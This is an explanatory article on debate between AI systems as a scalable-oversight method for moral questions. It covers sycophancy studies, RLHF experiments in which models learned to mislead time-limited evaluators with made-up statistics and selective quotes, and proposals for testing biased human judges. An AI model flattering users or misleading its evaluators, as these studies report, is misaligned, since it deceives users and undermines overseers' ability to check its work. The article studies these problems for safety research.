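# Debate between AI systems as a way to judge arguments on moral and philosophical questions

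## What problem is debate meant to solve, and how does it work?

Debate, in AI safety research, is a contest in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The systems, called debaters, learn from the verdicts by being rewarded for wins and penalized for losses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to check unaided. Value questions, whose answers depend on what is good, right or worth wanting and not on facts alone, are also hard to check because nobody has a set of known correct answers to compare against.

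In one small case, someone visited a park that had no bins, hung their rubbish on a tree, and asked online whether that was all right. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted the case from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of flattery in chatbots by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's model GPT-4o cleared the visitor of blame. "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," it wrote, adding that public parks are normally expected to provide bins.

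GPT-4o's reply makes roughly this argument: People who try to deal with their rubbish, and fail only because a park lacks the bins it should have, are not to blame. This visitor tried, and failed only because the park lacked the bins it should have. So the visitor is not to blame. The argument is valid, because anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true or, where they concern values, correct by some stated standard. The Reddit reply rejects the premise that the park should have had bins, so by its standard the argument is valid but unsound. The argument may still be persuasive, which means only that it tends to win over whoever is judging. It is courteous, gives a reason, and spares the reader an awkward conclusion. A rater with a minute to compare two replies could easily prefer it.

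People tend to prefer flattering replies. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, and found that eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They then ran three experiments in which 2,405 participants got either a flattering or a disapproving reply about a personal conflict. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. Those who got flattering replies were also surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise. The study relied on the forum's votes to decide who was wrong, although the result held up when the researchers used paid crowdworkers as the baseline. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they only compare approval with open disapproval.

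### Training on approval

These preferences matter because developers train models on them. Approval-based training rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. A model first learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

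In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the function σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every answer that corrects the user. After training, the model will agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. The formula has no term for truth, so training favors true answers only to the extent that raters reward them, and raters who cannot check an answer can reward only how it looks.

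Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under light training, agreement with a user's false belief increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if they get a lower one. To see how often agreeing answers get the higher reward, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on 30 to 40% of prompts. When they then sampled several answers and kept the one with the best score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

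So approval-based training does teach honesty wherever raters reliably prefer a correction. Shapira and colleagues contrast it with training on rewards that a machine can verify, such as a program's unit tests or a proof checker. Bias in a verifiable reward is a bug that somebody can fix, whereas bias in a preference reward accurately reflects what the raters liked. All their prompts had known factual answers, so the 30 to 40% figure does not carry over to moral questions, which have no proof checker.

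### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

The most often cited experiment on this point is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF increased the share of output that evaluators approved by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the share that was correct barely changed.

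More worryingly, evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong outputs as right. On the reading task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose one. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators were trying as hard as before. Some of the wrong answers they accepted contained made-up statistics or quoted a sentence from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones still passed the few tests that evaluators wrote for them.

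It is now unclear how much of this result is due to RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported what they regard as major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the training run cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, more than 86% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the passage. Under those conditions, a model could learn only to sound right. When they reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose above 70%. With the short passages restored, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. They did not repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that they had left out the information deliberately, to imitate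 judges with no time to read. Both sides accept that the risk is real in principle, but the size of the effect reported in 2024 should probably carry little weight.

Other evidence is mixed. In experiments from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

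Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), however, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models and found most of it in place before preference training began (*Don't Blame The Preferences*). Across the three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one benchmark, users describe their own views before asking for the model's opinion on questions in philosophy, politics and AI research. After preference training, the rate of siding with the user on these questions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% in one model and from 79.6% to 81.8% in another, and stayed at 91.8% in the third.

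Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of the conflicting findings. They separated two behaviours in thirteen versions of five models. After initial training on text, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent. That second behaviour was present in every model after later training.

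This means raters are to blame for less of the problem that debate addresses, but the problem remains. Models pick up a good deal of agreeableness from the text and sample conversations they learn from, and approval-based training has no dependable way to correct it on questions where raters can't tell a good argument from one that only looks good.

### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues start from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person can't do but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. Further up, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system could be trained to point flaws out. But a claimed flaw may itself be flawed, and that objection may need an answer too. Debate lets the exchange run until the person has enough to decide. The simplest version goes like this:

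1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge, a person in the original proposal, reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns a debater to the false side, unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest. Both debaters can be copies of one model that practises against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn Go. To save human time, a reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most rounds. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate. The hope is that a model trained against an opponent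 ready to expose its flaws will give answers that withstand scrutiny. A separate body of empirical research examines whether training on verdicts has this effect.

The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies against a capable opponent will usually lose, and honesty is the best strategy for both. In game theory terms, both sides tell the truth at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the claim is false, the same training will produce better liars. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting.

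In their own small first test, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it didn't have to, and could win with any wrong guess by the judge, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit. The test also favoured honesty in a way that arguments in words do not, because neither side could misreport a pixel.

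### Alaska or Bali

The paper's worked example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. If the debate stopped there, Bob would win, since Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought about passports and now favors Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favors Bali again. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

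The judge would have felt confident after the second statement, and confident of the opposite after the third, so the debate does not end when the judge feels they have heard enough. Alice also cannot respond to the passport point by switching to Hawaii. Hawaii may well be the best destination, but by switching she concedes that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, and she loses. This rule would be absurd between friends planning a trip, but Irving and colleagues accept it because they care about the result of training, and a fully trained Alice would have opened with Hawaii.

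The example is partly a value question, since the best holiday depends on what the traveller wants. It is an easy one because the traveller is the judge, the traveller's own wants are the standard, and the deciding points are facts about passports. A debate over whether it is wrong to eat animals has none of these advantages. The paper does address one complication that value questions can raise. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and a judge should reward her for admitting ignorance if she can defend the admission. Bob would beat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

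### How one line of argument stands for a whole tree

The full case for Alaska or Bali would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February, and every reply to every point about each. These arguments form a tree, with each statement branching into all its possible answers, and it quickly grows too big for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree. That path can be evidence about the whole tree because the debaters choose it, and each has a strong incentive to choose well. If Bob had a stronger objection than the one he made, he would have made it. So when his objection fails, the judge can infer that the ones he left out would probably have failed too. Similarly, a weak Go player watching two professionals may not understand the moves, but the final score is good evidence of who is stronger.

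The paper also uses a cleaner example from arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The true count is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. Bob says that she is wrong, so Alice has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures must be wrong too, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch an error in a count over a million numbers by doing some addition and testing one number.

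This works because a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to find. But many arguments, including many moral ones, add up a dozen weak considerations and can survive the loss of any one. Irving and colleagues concede that such arguments fit their rules awkwardly. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if that confidence is overstated. The method also needs an opponent who can find the bad part. Later work on obfuscated arguments casts doubt on this assumption, because these arguments have so many plausible steps that nobody can locate the flaw.

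### What the complexity result assumes about the judge

The paper supports the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, even if it is slow to find, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It contains P and NP, along with the problem of finding perfect play in games of limited length.

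We can replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no.

| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H accepts q on its own | P |
| One system | Some evidence x exists that makes H accept | NP |
| Two systems, one statement each | Some x exists that makes H accept whatever reply y the opponent gives | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
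| Two systems, many turns | The first system can always find a next statement that keeps it winning | PSPACE |

The second row corresponds to ordinary approval-based training, in which one system produces an answer and a judge evaluates it. The last row corresponds to debate. Adding an opponent extends the range of questions the same limited judge can settle, from those whose answers it can check to a far larger class. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. No real system plays perfectly, and they don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

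The theorem also assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem. That judge applies one rule, never tires, has no stake in the outcome and is always right about the final step. Human judges can't be tailored in this way. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion, and they leave open whether people are good enough judges for debate to work.

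Human judges may do better than feared when a dispute comes down to logic. The paper describes a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. If the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference and accept the premises behind it, the judge only has to see whether the conclusion follows, which may be possible without knowing what the technical terms mean. But this only checks validity, so it doesn't help when debaters agree on the logic and disagree about a premise, as GPT-4o and the Reddit reply did over the bins. Had those two been debating, the last step would have been a judgment about what parks and their visitors owe each other. The theorem assumes that the judge gets that step right, and the paper itself identifies complex moral questions as a likely place for scepticism.

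### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Debate is difficult to test on people because the debaters should be more capable than the judge, and in 2018 AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. The experimenter creates this information asymmetry by letting the debaters see something that the judge cannot, such as a picture or a text. The experimenter knows the right answer and can score the verdicts.

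To make sense of judges' scores in debate, experiments usually compare them with scores in consultancy, where one system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant can have the same abilities as a debater and see the same hidden material, but it has no opponent. When it argues for a wrong answer, the judge has to find the weak point alone, which is roughly the position of a rater in approval-based training, except that the judge can ask questions. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is the likely reason. That is still a modest result, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave a judge worse off than no help at all, so it also helps to know how the judges did on their own.

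## How did its authors propose to test debate on value questions?

An experimenter who hides a picture or a text from the judge can score the verdict against a right answer, but a moral question has nothing comparable to hide. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues described a game in which two people who can see a photo argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a third person who can't see it judges. They conceded that success at this game would still leave room for doubt about moral questions. Their main doubt was about the judge, who is a person in all these proposals: "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?"

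Irving and colleagues sketched a test in a single sentence. An experimenter picks a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, and sees how the bias changes as the debate gets longer. In a one-step debate, the judge hears only an answer. A second step adds an objection, and a third adds a reply to it. If the bias shrinks with each step, the opponent is helping, but if it grows, the debaters have probably found the bias and are exploiting it. The experimenter needs only a measurable bias, not a full set of right answers. On OpenAI's blog, they called it important to find out whether biased human judges could still produce aligned behaviour on value-laden questions.

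### Judges who believe what they want to hear

If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to correct it, because debates narrow to the points the debaters disagree about, and the judge may disagree with both of them about something else. For example, Alice might argue that a town should refuse to house refugees because residents would be less happy. Bob replies that the refugees' happiness counts too. Alice accepts this and moves on to another point. A judge who privately gives refugees no weight will find Bob's reply weak and will never hear anyone defend it.

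Irving and colleagues listed several possible remedies for judges' bias. A majority vote of several judges might beat one judge. Better judges could get more weight, and psychologists had partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions might also help, since people score higher on science tests when asked what they know rather than what they believe. The evidence on time pressure was mixed, and one study found that strong negative emotions reduced the bias. Most of this research was about logic and science, so its bearing on moral bias is a guess. The debaters will also try to reduce or inflame the judge's bias, and whether this helps or hurts depends on which is easier.

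Researchers still considered systematic human error one of debate's weak points in 2025. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a rule to limit the damage. One debater, Alice, argues for a statement, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers on a small share of questions, ε, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many mistakes. It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer them towards that 1%.

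A commenter on the post asked how to measure ε on questions with no ground truth. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful, then lower it a little, though this doesn't measure how often the judges are wrong.

### Do opinions settle?

One test proposed in 2018 doesn't require a right answer to compare against. Experimenters can ask for the judge's opinion throughout a debate to see whether it settles by the end. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view, the method isn't working.

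In the holiday debate, the judge went from Bali to Alaska and back to Bali. After each statement, a judge could report the probability that Alaska is the better choice. Reports of 30%, 80%, 25%, 28% and 27% would show that the judge had settled, while 30%, 80%, 25%, 75% and 30% would not. This check is appealing for moral questions because the experimenter can collect the numbers without deciding who is right. It can expose a failed debate, but a judge too prejudiced to listen would settle at the first statement and pass, so passing doesn't confirm that the debate succeeded.

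Some moral questions may never be settled, and in those cases a debater can earn the reward for a justified admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a board game. Alice says that the game will take more than 100 moves to decide. She then plays to delay the result, while Bob tries to win within 100 moves. If he succeeds, the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice was right to say she couldn't answer it.

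Debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won, but users would notice that. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater confidently answers a question it should have called open and its opponent can't win by pointing this out. On moral questions, the second failure seems more dangerous because a judge with strong feelings is likely to want a confident answer.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that when people disagree too much about an ethical question, or are too unreliable in judging it, the winning answer should be that we don't know yet. This relies on what he called "a very strong assumption about the world", that humanity can safely put off its largest ethical decisions. A driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once, but Irving believed that humanity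 doesn't have to choose a direction for civilisation so quickly.

### People in place of AI debaters

Language models in 2019 could not sustain a serious debate, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, where a person secretly plays the part of the machine, although here the substitution would not be secret. The experiments would then be pure social science, in which OpenAI's debate team had no experience.

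Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Debaters picked at random may be bad liars, so honesty could win only because they lack practice. Experimenters therefore have to train debaters, let them play one another and keep the winners, though even this doesn't rule out a better lie that nobody has found.

Irving and Askell gave nine requirements for a good test question, the last two of them optional:

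1. The experimenters know the true answer, so they can score the verdict.
2. Some false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the truth beforehand.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge directly.
4. A complete argument for the answer is too long to fit in the debate. A debater who can write out a full proof doesn't need an opponent.
5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw.
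6. Liars have no "tells", such as a tone of voice or a pause while they invent something, because these wouldn't carry over to AI systems.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.
8. The task engages a known bias, such as racial or gender bias.
9. The task resembles real questions that people would put to AI systems, in fields such as science, mathematics and ethics.

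Irving and Askell admitted that the requirements conflict. On value questions, the worst conflict is between the first and the last two. Debate is most useful where there is no other source of truth, because developers who had such a source could train on it directly. Without one, though, an experimenter can't tell whether debate gave the right answer. They took the right answer to be roughly what people would conclude with their biases corrected and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but no experimenter can look that up. They planned to begin with questions whose answers can be verified and move towards value-laden ones.

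The podcast's host asked Irving what success would mean for a debate on a normative question. Irving replied that a test needs a source of truth, and suggested two partial substitutes, which are agreement between experts and a norm that we hold with high confidence even when we don't know the full answer.

### Experts before a lay judge

For the first of these, experimenters recruit two experts in a field the judge knows little about and choose a question on which the experts agree. A coin flip decides which expert has to lie. The experimenters also specify what the judge may look up, such as a sentence or paragraph from Wikipedia. Irving and Askell named science, law, ethics, cricket and local customs as possible fields.

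In ethics, the two debaters might be moral philosophers who agree that a promise made under threat isn't binding. One would try to persuade a lay judge that it is, and the other would argue honestly that it isn't. If the honest philosopher won, the experimenters would know that the judge had come to share the philosophers' opinion. Irving and Askell called expert agreement only "approximate truth" but considered it good enough for informative experiments. That is easier to accept in physics, where agreement usually rests on measurements, than in ethics, where two philosophers may agree because they had the same teachers.

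Ethics has a practical advantage as a subject for testing debate because its experts may be better at arguing for a false claim. Most experts have practice only in trying to tell the truth, so a physicist told to defend a falsehood may do it badly and make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. Irving and Askell thought people in law, politics and philosophy might be exceptions, with some training in building a misleading but consistent case.

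### The résumé test

The second substitute is a neater way to test debate without knowing the right answer. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real job advertisers, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggested giving human judges a similar choice (should we call this applicant back?) and adding a few steps of debate. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

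The test would measure the difference in callback rates when the same résumés carry white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges working alone call back 60% of applicants with white-sounding names and 50% of those with Black-sounding names. After three steps of debate, the rates are 48% and 47%. Debate has reduced the bias by narrowing the gap from ten points to one, even though nobody can say whether 48% is too high or too low. If the rates had moved to 65% and 45%, the debaters would have made the bias worse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described that failure as a winning debater subtly using the name to make the judge afraid of the applicant.

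Debate could help here for two reasons. An argument that relies on the name, even indirectly, may sound so racist once stated that the judge recoils from it. An opponent can also raise a question that the judge would never think to ask, and has an incentive to do so. Irving imagined well-meaning people who break the hiring decision into smaller questions and let racism influence each answer, because none of them asks whether the name is affecting their judgment.

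A gap of zero doesn't show that a judge decides well, because a judge who rejects everybody also has a gap of zero, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. Irving and Askell pointed out another weakness: the employers in the original experiment didn't know they were being studied. Judges who do know may try harder to be fair, leaving debate little bias to remove.

A larger limit is that the test's standard comes from a moral question that most people regard as settled. The same design would work for any other feature that people agree should be irrelevant, but not for a debate about eating animals, because the two sides disagree about whether species is relevant.

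Irving and Askell also considered choices between gambles, where psychologists have catalogued many biases. In one example, the choice is between a certain $2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. The gamble pays $2.20 on average. A debater can show this in one line, which may leave a dishonest opponent too little room to compete, so the example may fail the fourth requirement.

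### Strong judges, weak judges and a threshold

Irving and Askell meant these tests to show what kind of judges people are. They thought debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies. If a biased judge is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, debaters will be rewarded for exposing it, and the verdicts will be better than the judge could have reached alone. But a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for doing that, which makes the verdicts worse. If so, there is some threshold of ability above which debate improves verdicts and below which it makes them worse.

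Askell, a philosopher then working with OpenAI on debate, had put the idea in more moral terms at a 2018 conference in London, describing the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness". People above it would want to correct a decision if told it was biased, and the system would learn from the corrected judgment. The system might learn to appeal to the worst natures of people below it. Askell called the hypothesis speculative.

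Irving and Askell mention a similar result about voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, when they discuss teams of judges. It concerns majority votes between two answers. If each of eleven judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Adding more judges moves the majority's accuracy further from 50% in either direction. The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. But whole societies often share moral prejudices, and in that case a bigger panel mostly repeats the same error.

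No theorem gives a comparable number for debate. Irving and Askell described their threshold as only an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong. There might be a wide middle region instead of a sharp threshold, or the threshold might vary so much by question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The second possibility matters for value questions because someone who judges physics disputes very well could still judge immigration disputes poorly.

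Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates, in case ordinary people don't judge well enough for debate to work. Their model was Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Practice and teamwork improved their forecasts. Similar research might find superjudges or train them.

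Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but experimenters selecting superjudges would have to score them on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions without them. Irving and Askell said that debate could be trusted only if the skill did carry over, and that nobody had tested whether it did. They also warned that any method of selecting judges could introduce biases. This is a serious worry on value questions, where a filter for good judgment might select people who share the experimenters' politics.

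### What the authors tried

Irving and Askell tried only two of these set-ups, both informally and neither on a value question. The honest player usually won the cat-and-dog game, but the authors didn't trust the result much because a judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. That is much easier for a player describing the real dog than for one inventing a cat.

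Irving and Askell also held a few expert debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the judge misunderstood the question early on and said little, so the honest debater never learned of the mistake or corrected it. The dishonest debater convinced even the judge who was present. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. They said that the transcript wasn't meant as real data.

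They concluded that debaters need to know what the judge is thinking. This should apply at least as much to moral debates, where the obstacle may be a premise the judge has never stated. Irving conceded in the interview that debaters could also use this knowledge to exploit the judge.

The two founding papers reported no results from the biased-domain test, the résumé test, an expert debate on ethics or a search for superjudges. Most later work pursued the factual half of the programme. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) set out a research agenda at Anthropic that drew heavily on both papers, and its stated aim was to answer "factual questions no human could otherwise answer". Later experiments with human judges also used questions with known answers.

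Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, also found little empirical research on judges' cognitive biases in this kind of oversight. In their main experiment, which didn't involve debate, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. If that happens with questions on law and surgery, where people can find evidence, there is little reason to expect them to be more open to correction about their morals.

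UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda the institute offers to fund, still lists open problems inspired by Irving and Askell, including whether raters would judge better if they talked with each other or had more time to reflect. It names "moral blind spots" as one cause of human error. It assumes that the quality of every output being judged can be known in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

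## What makes a verdict right when no answer is known?

We can't say that debate led a judge to the right answer on a moral question without some idea of what makes a moral answer right. Philosophers disagree about this, and most of their positions belong to one of three families. We can compare the families by applying each to the question of whether the law should let people sell a kidney.

### Three accounts of a right answer

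Moral realists think the kidney question has an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, much as there are 78,498 primes below one million whether or not anybody counts them. If they are right, a debate is a way to detect that answer. It could fail without anyone noticing, because the debaters, the judge and every later reader might agree and still be wrong. The main objection is that we can check a thermometer against boiling water, but we seem to have nothing to check a moral verdict against except more moral opinions. Realists can reply that mathematics succeeds despite a similar problem, although mathematicians agree about proofs far more than people agree about the kidney question. Irving and Askell set the dispute aside in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, writing that whether or not some actions are good in this objective sense, it is not yet available as a target for training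 AI.

The political philosopher John Rawls described another standard, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with confident judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until everything fits. For example, someone might believe that adults may do what they like with their own bodies, and also that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery. These beliefs conflict, so they might limit the principle to choices that leave people free to choose again later. The revised principle would still allow someone to sell one kidney. If they find that sale repugnant, they need to revise the principle again or reconsider their judgment about the sale.

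Irving and Askell's version is more demanding because it assumes the person has all the knowledge in the world, corrected biases, and unlimited time. Debate would be a way to reach that person's conclusion sooner, with the opponent raising objections that the judge would eventually have thought of. A verdict would be right if the judge would still stand by it after all that thinking. But it would be right only for that judge, and Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to still disagree even at reflective equilibrium. They thought an AI system could put such questions off or choose an action that is reasonable on either view.

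The main objection is that this ideal end point may not exist. Irving and Askell conceded that the concept may not be well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy mix of reasoning and emotion. If the order in which people hear the arguments affects where they end up, they have several possible end points and no obvious way to choose between them. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, describe a well-known example. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they tend to disapprove if they have just considered pushing a large man into its path to save the five. These are quick answers to short stories, so they make it plausible, but don't prove, that the result of unlimited reflection would also depend on order. Another objection is that it seems possible for someone's convictions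 to fit together perfectly and still be vile.

Other philosophers deny that the kidney question has a right answer. Some think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe anything, while others think that they try to describe something that doesn't exist. Both groups can still accept that some people reason about morality better than others. On this view, the judge grades the arguments rather than the answer, so the same answer could deserve to win one debate and lose another. Users who took a trained model's opening answer without running the debate would then miss the arguments that determine whether it deserves to win.

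The difficulty for this view is explaining what makes reasoning better. In most fields, reasoning counts as good if it tends to produce right answers. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023) started from the expectation that correct answers would come with better arguments, and used problems such as reading comprehension and working out where someone took a photo. We can't check arguments about kidney sales against the correct answer if there isn't one. We could instead call reasoning good whenever it is consistent and factually accurate, but a careful fanatic's reasoning can meet that standard.

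An experimenter can start work without choosing between these views, because people who hold any of them would mark down an argument that contradicts itself or relies on made-up figures. They disagree about how to judge arguments that have neither fault.

### What a judge can check and what a judge must weigh

Suppose a debater argues that the law should allow any sale that leaves both buyer and seller better off, that kidney sales do this, and that the law should therefore allow them. A human judge can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. The judge can also ask for evidence on whether sellers end up better off, such as follow-up studies of their health and income. The judge can then test the principle on another case, such as vote selling, which may leave both parties better off but which most people want to stay illegal.

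The campaign against the British slave trade relied heavily on checks like these. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe it in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). The abolitionists first exposed the inconsistency of a nation proud of its liberty and Christianity running the trade. This won them the moral high ground but didn't answer the economic case for the trade, so Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence.

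In Parliament, William Wilberforce argued against the slave trade from its defenders' own premises. They said that the colonies needed new captives because the enslaved population had too few children to sustain itself, and they relied on Edward Long's history of Jamaica. Wilberforce pointed out that, according to Long, enslaved people with the lightest work had the most children, so less brutal owners would not need the trade. In 1792, three-quarters of the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition, and in 1807 both houses voted to end the trade. Mercier and Sperber accept that economics and international politics also played a part.

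None of these checks settles how much a life saved by a bought kidney counts against the pressure that the money puts on a poor seller. The judge has to weigh that, and most of the disagreement may lie there. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021) found that liberals and conservatives, in the American sense, generally agreed on which moral arguments apply to which side of an issue. This result supports the theory that they differ over which of those arguments matter to them. After a debate, two judges could therefore agree on every consideration for and against kidney sales and still be as divided as before.

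Psychologists who study groups draw a similar line. Intellective tasks have a demonstrably correct answer, while judgmental tasks call for an evaluation that nobody can demonstrate to be correct. In a 1986 paper on groups solving mathematical problems, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group shares a conceptual system, such as arithmetic.
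2. It has enough information to solve the problem.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. A member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

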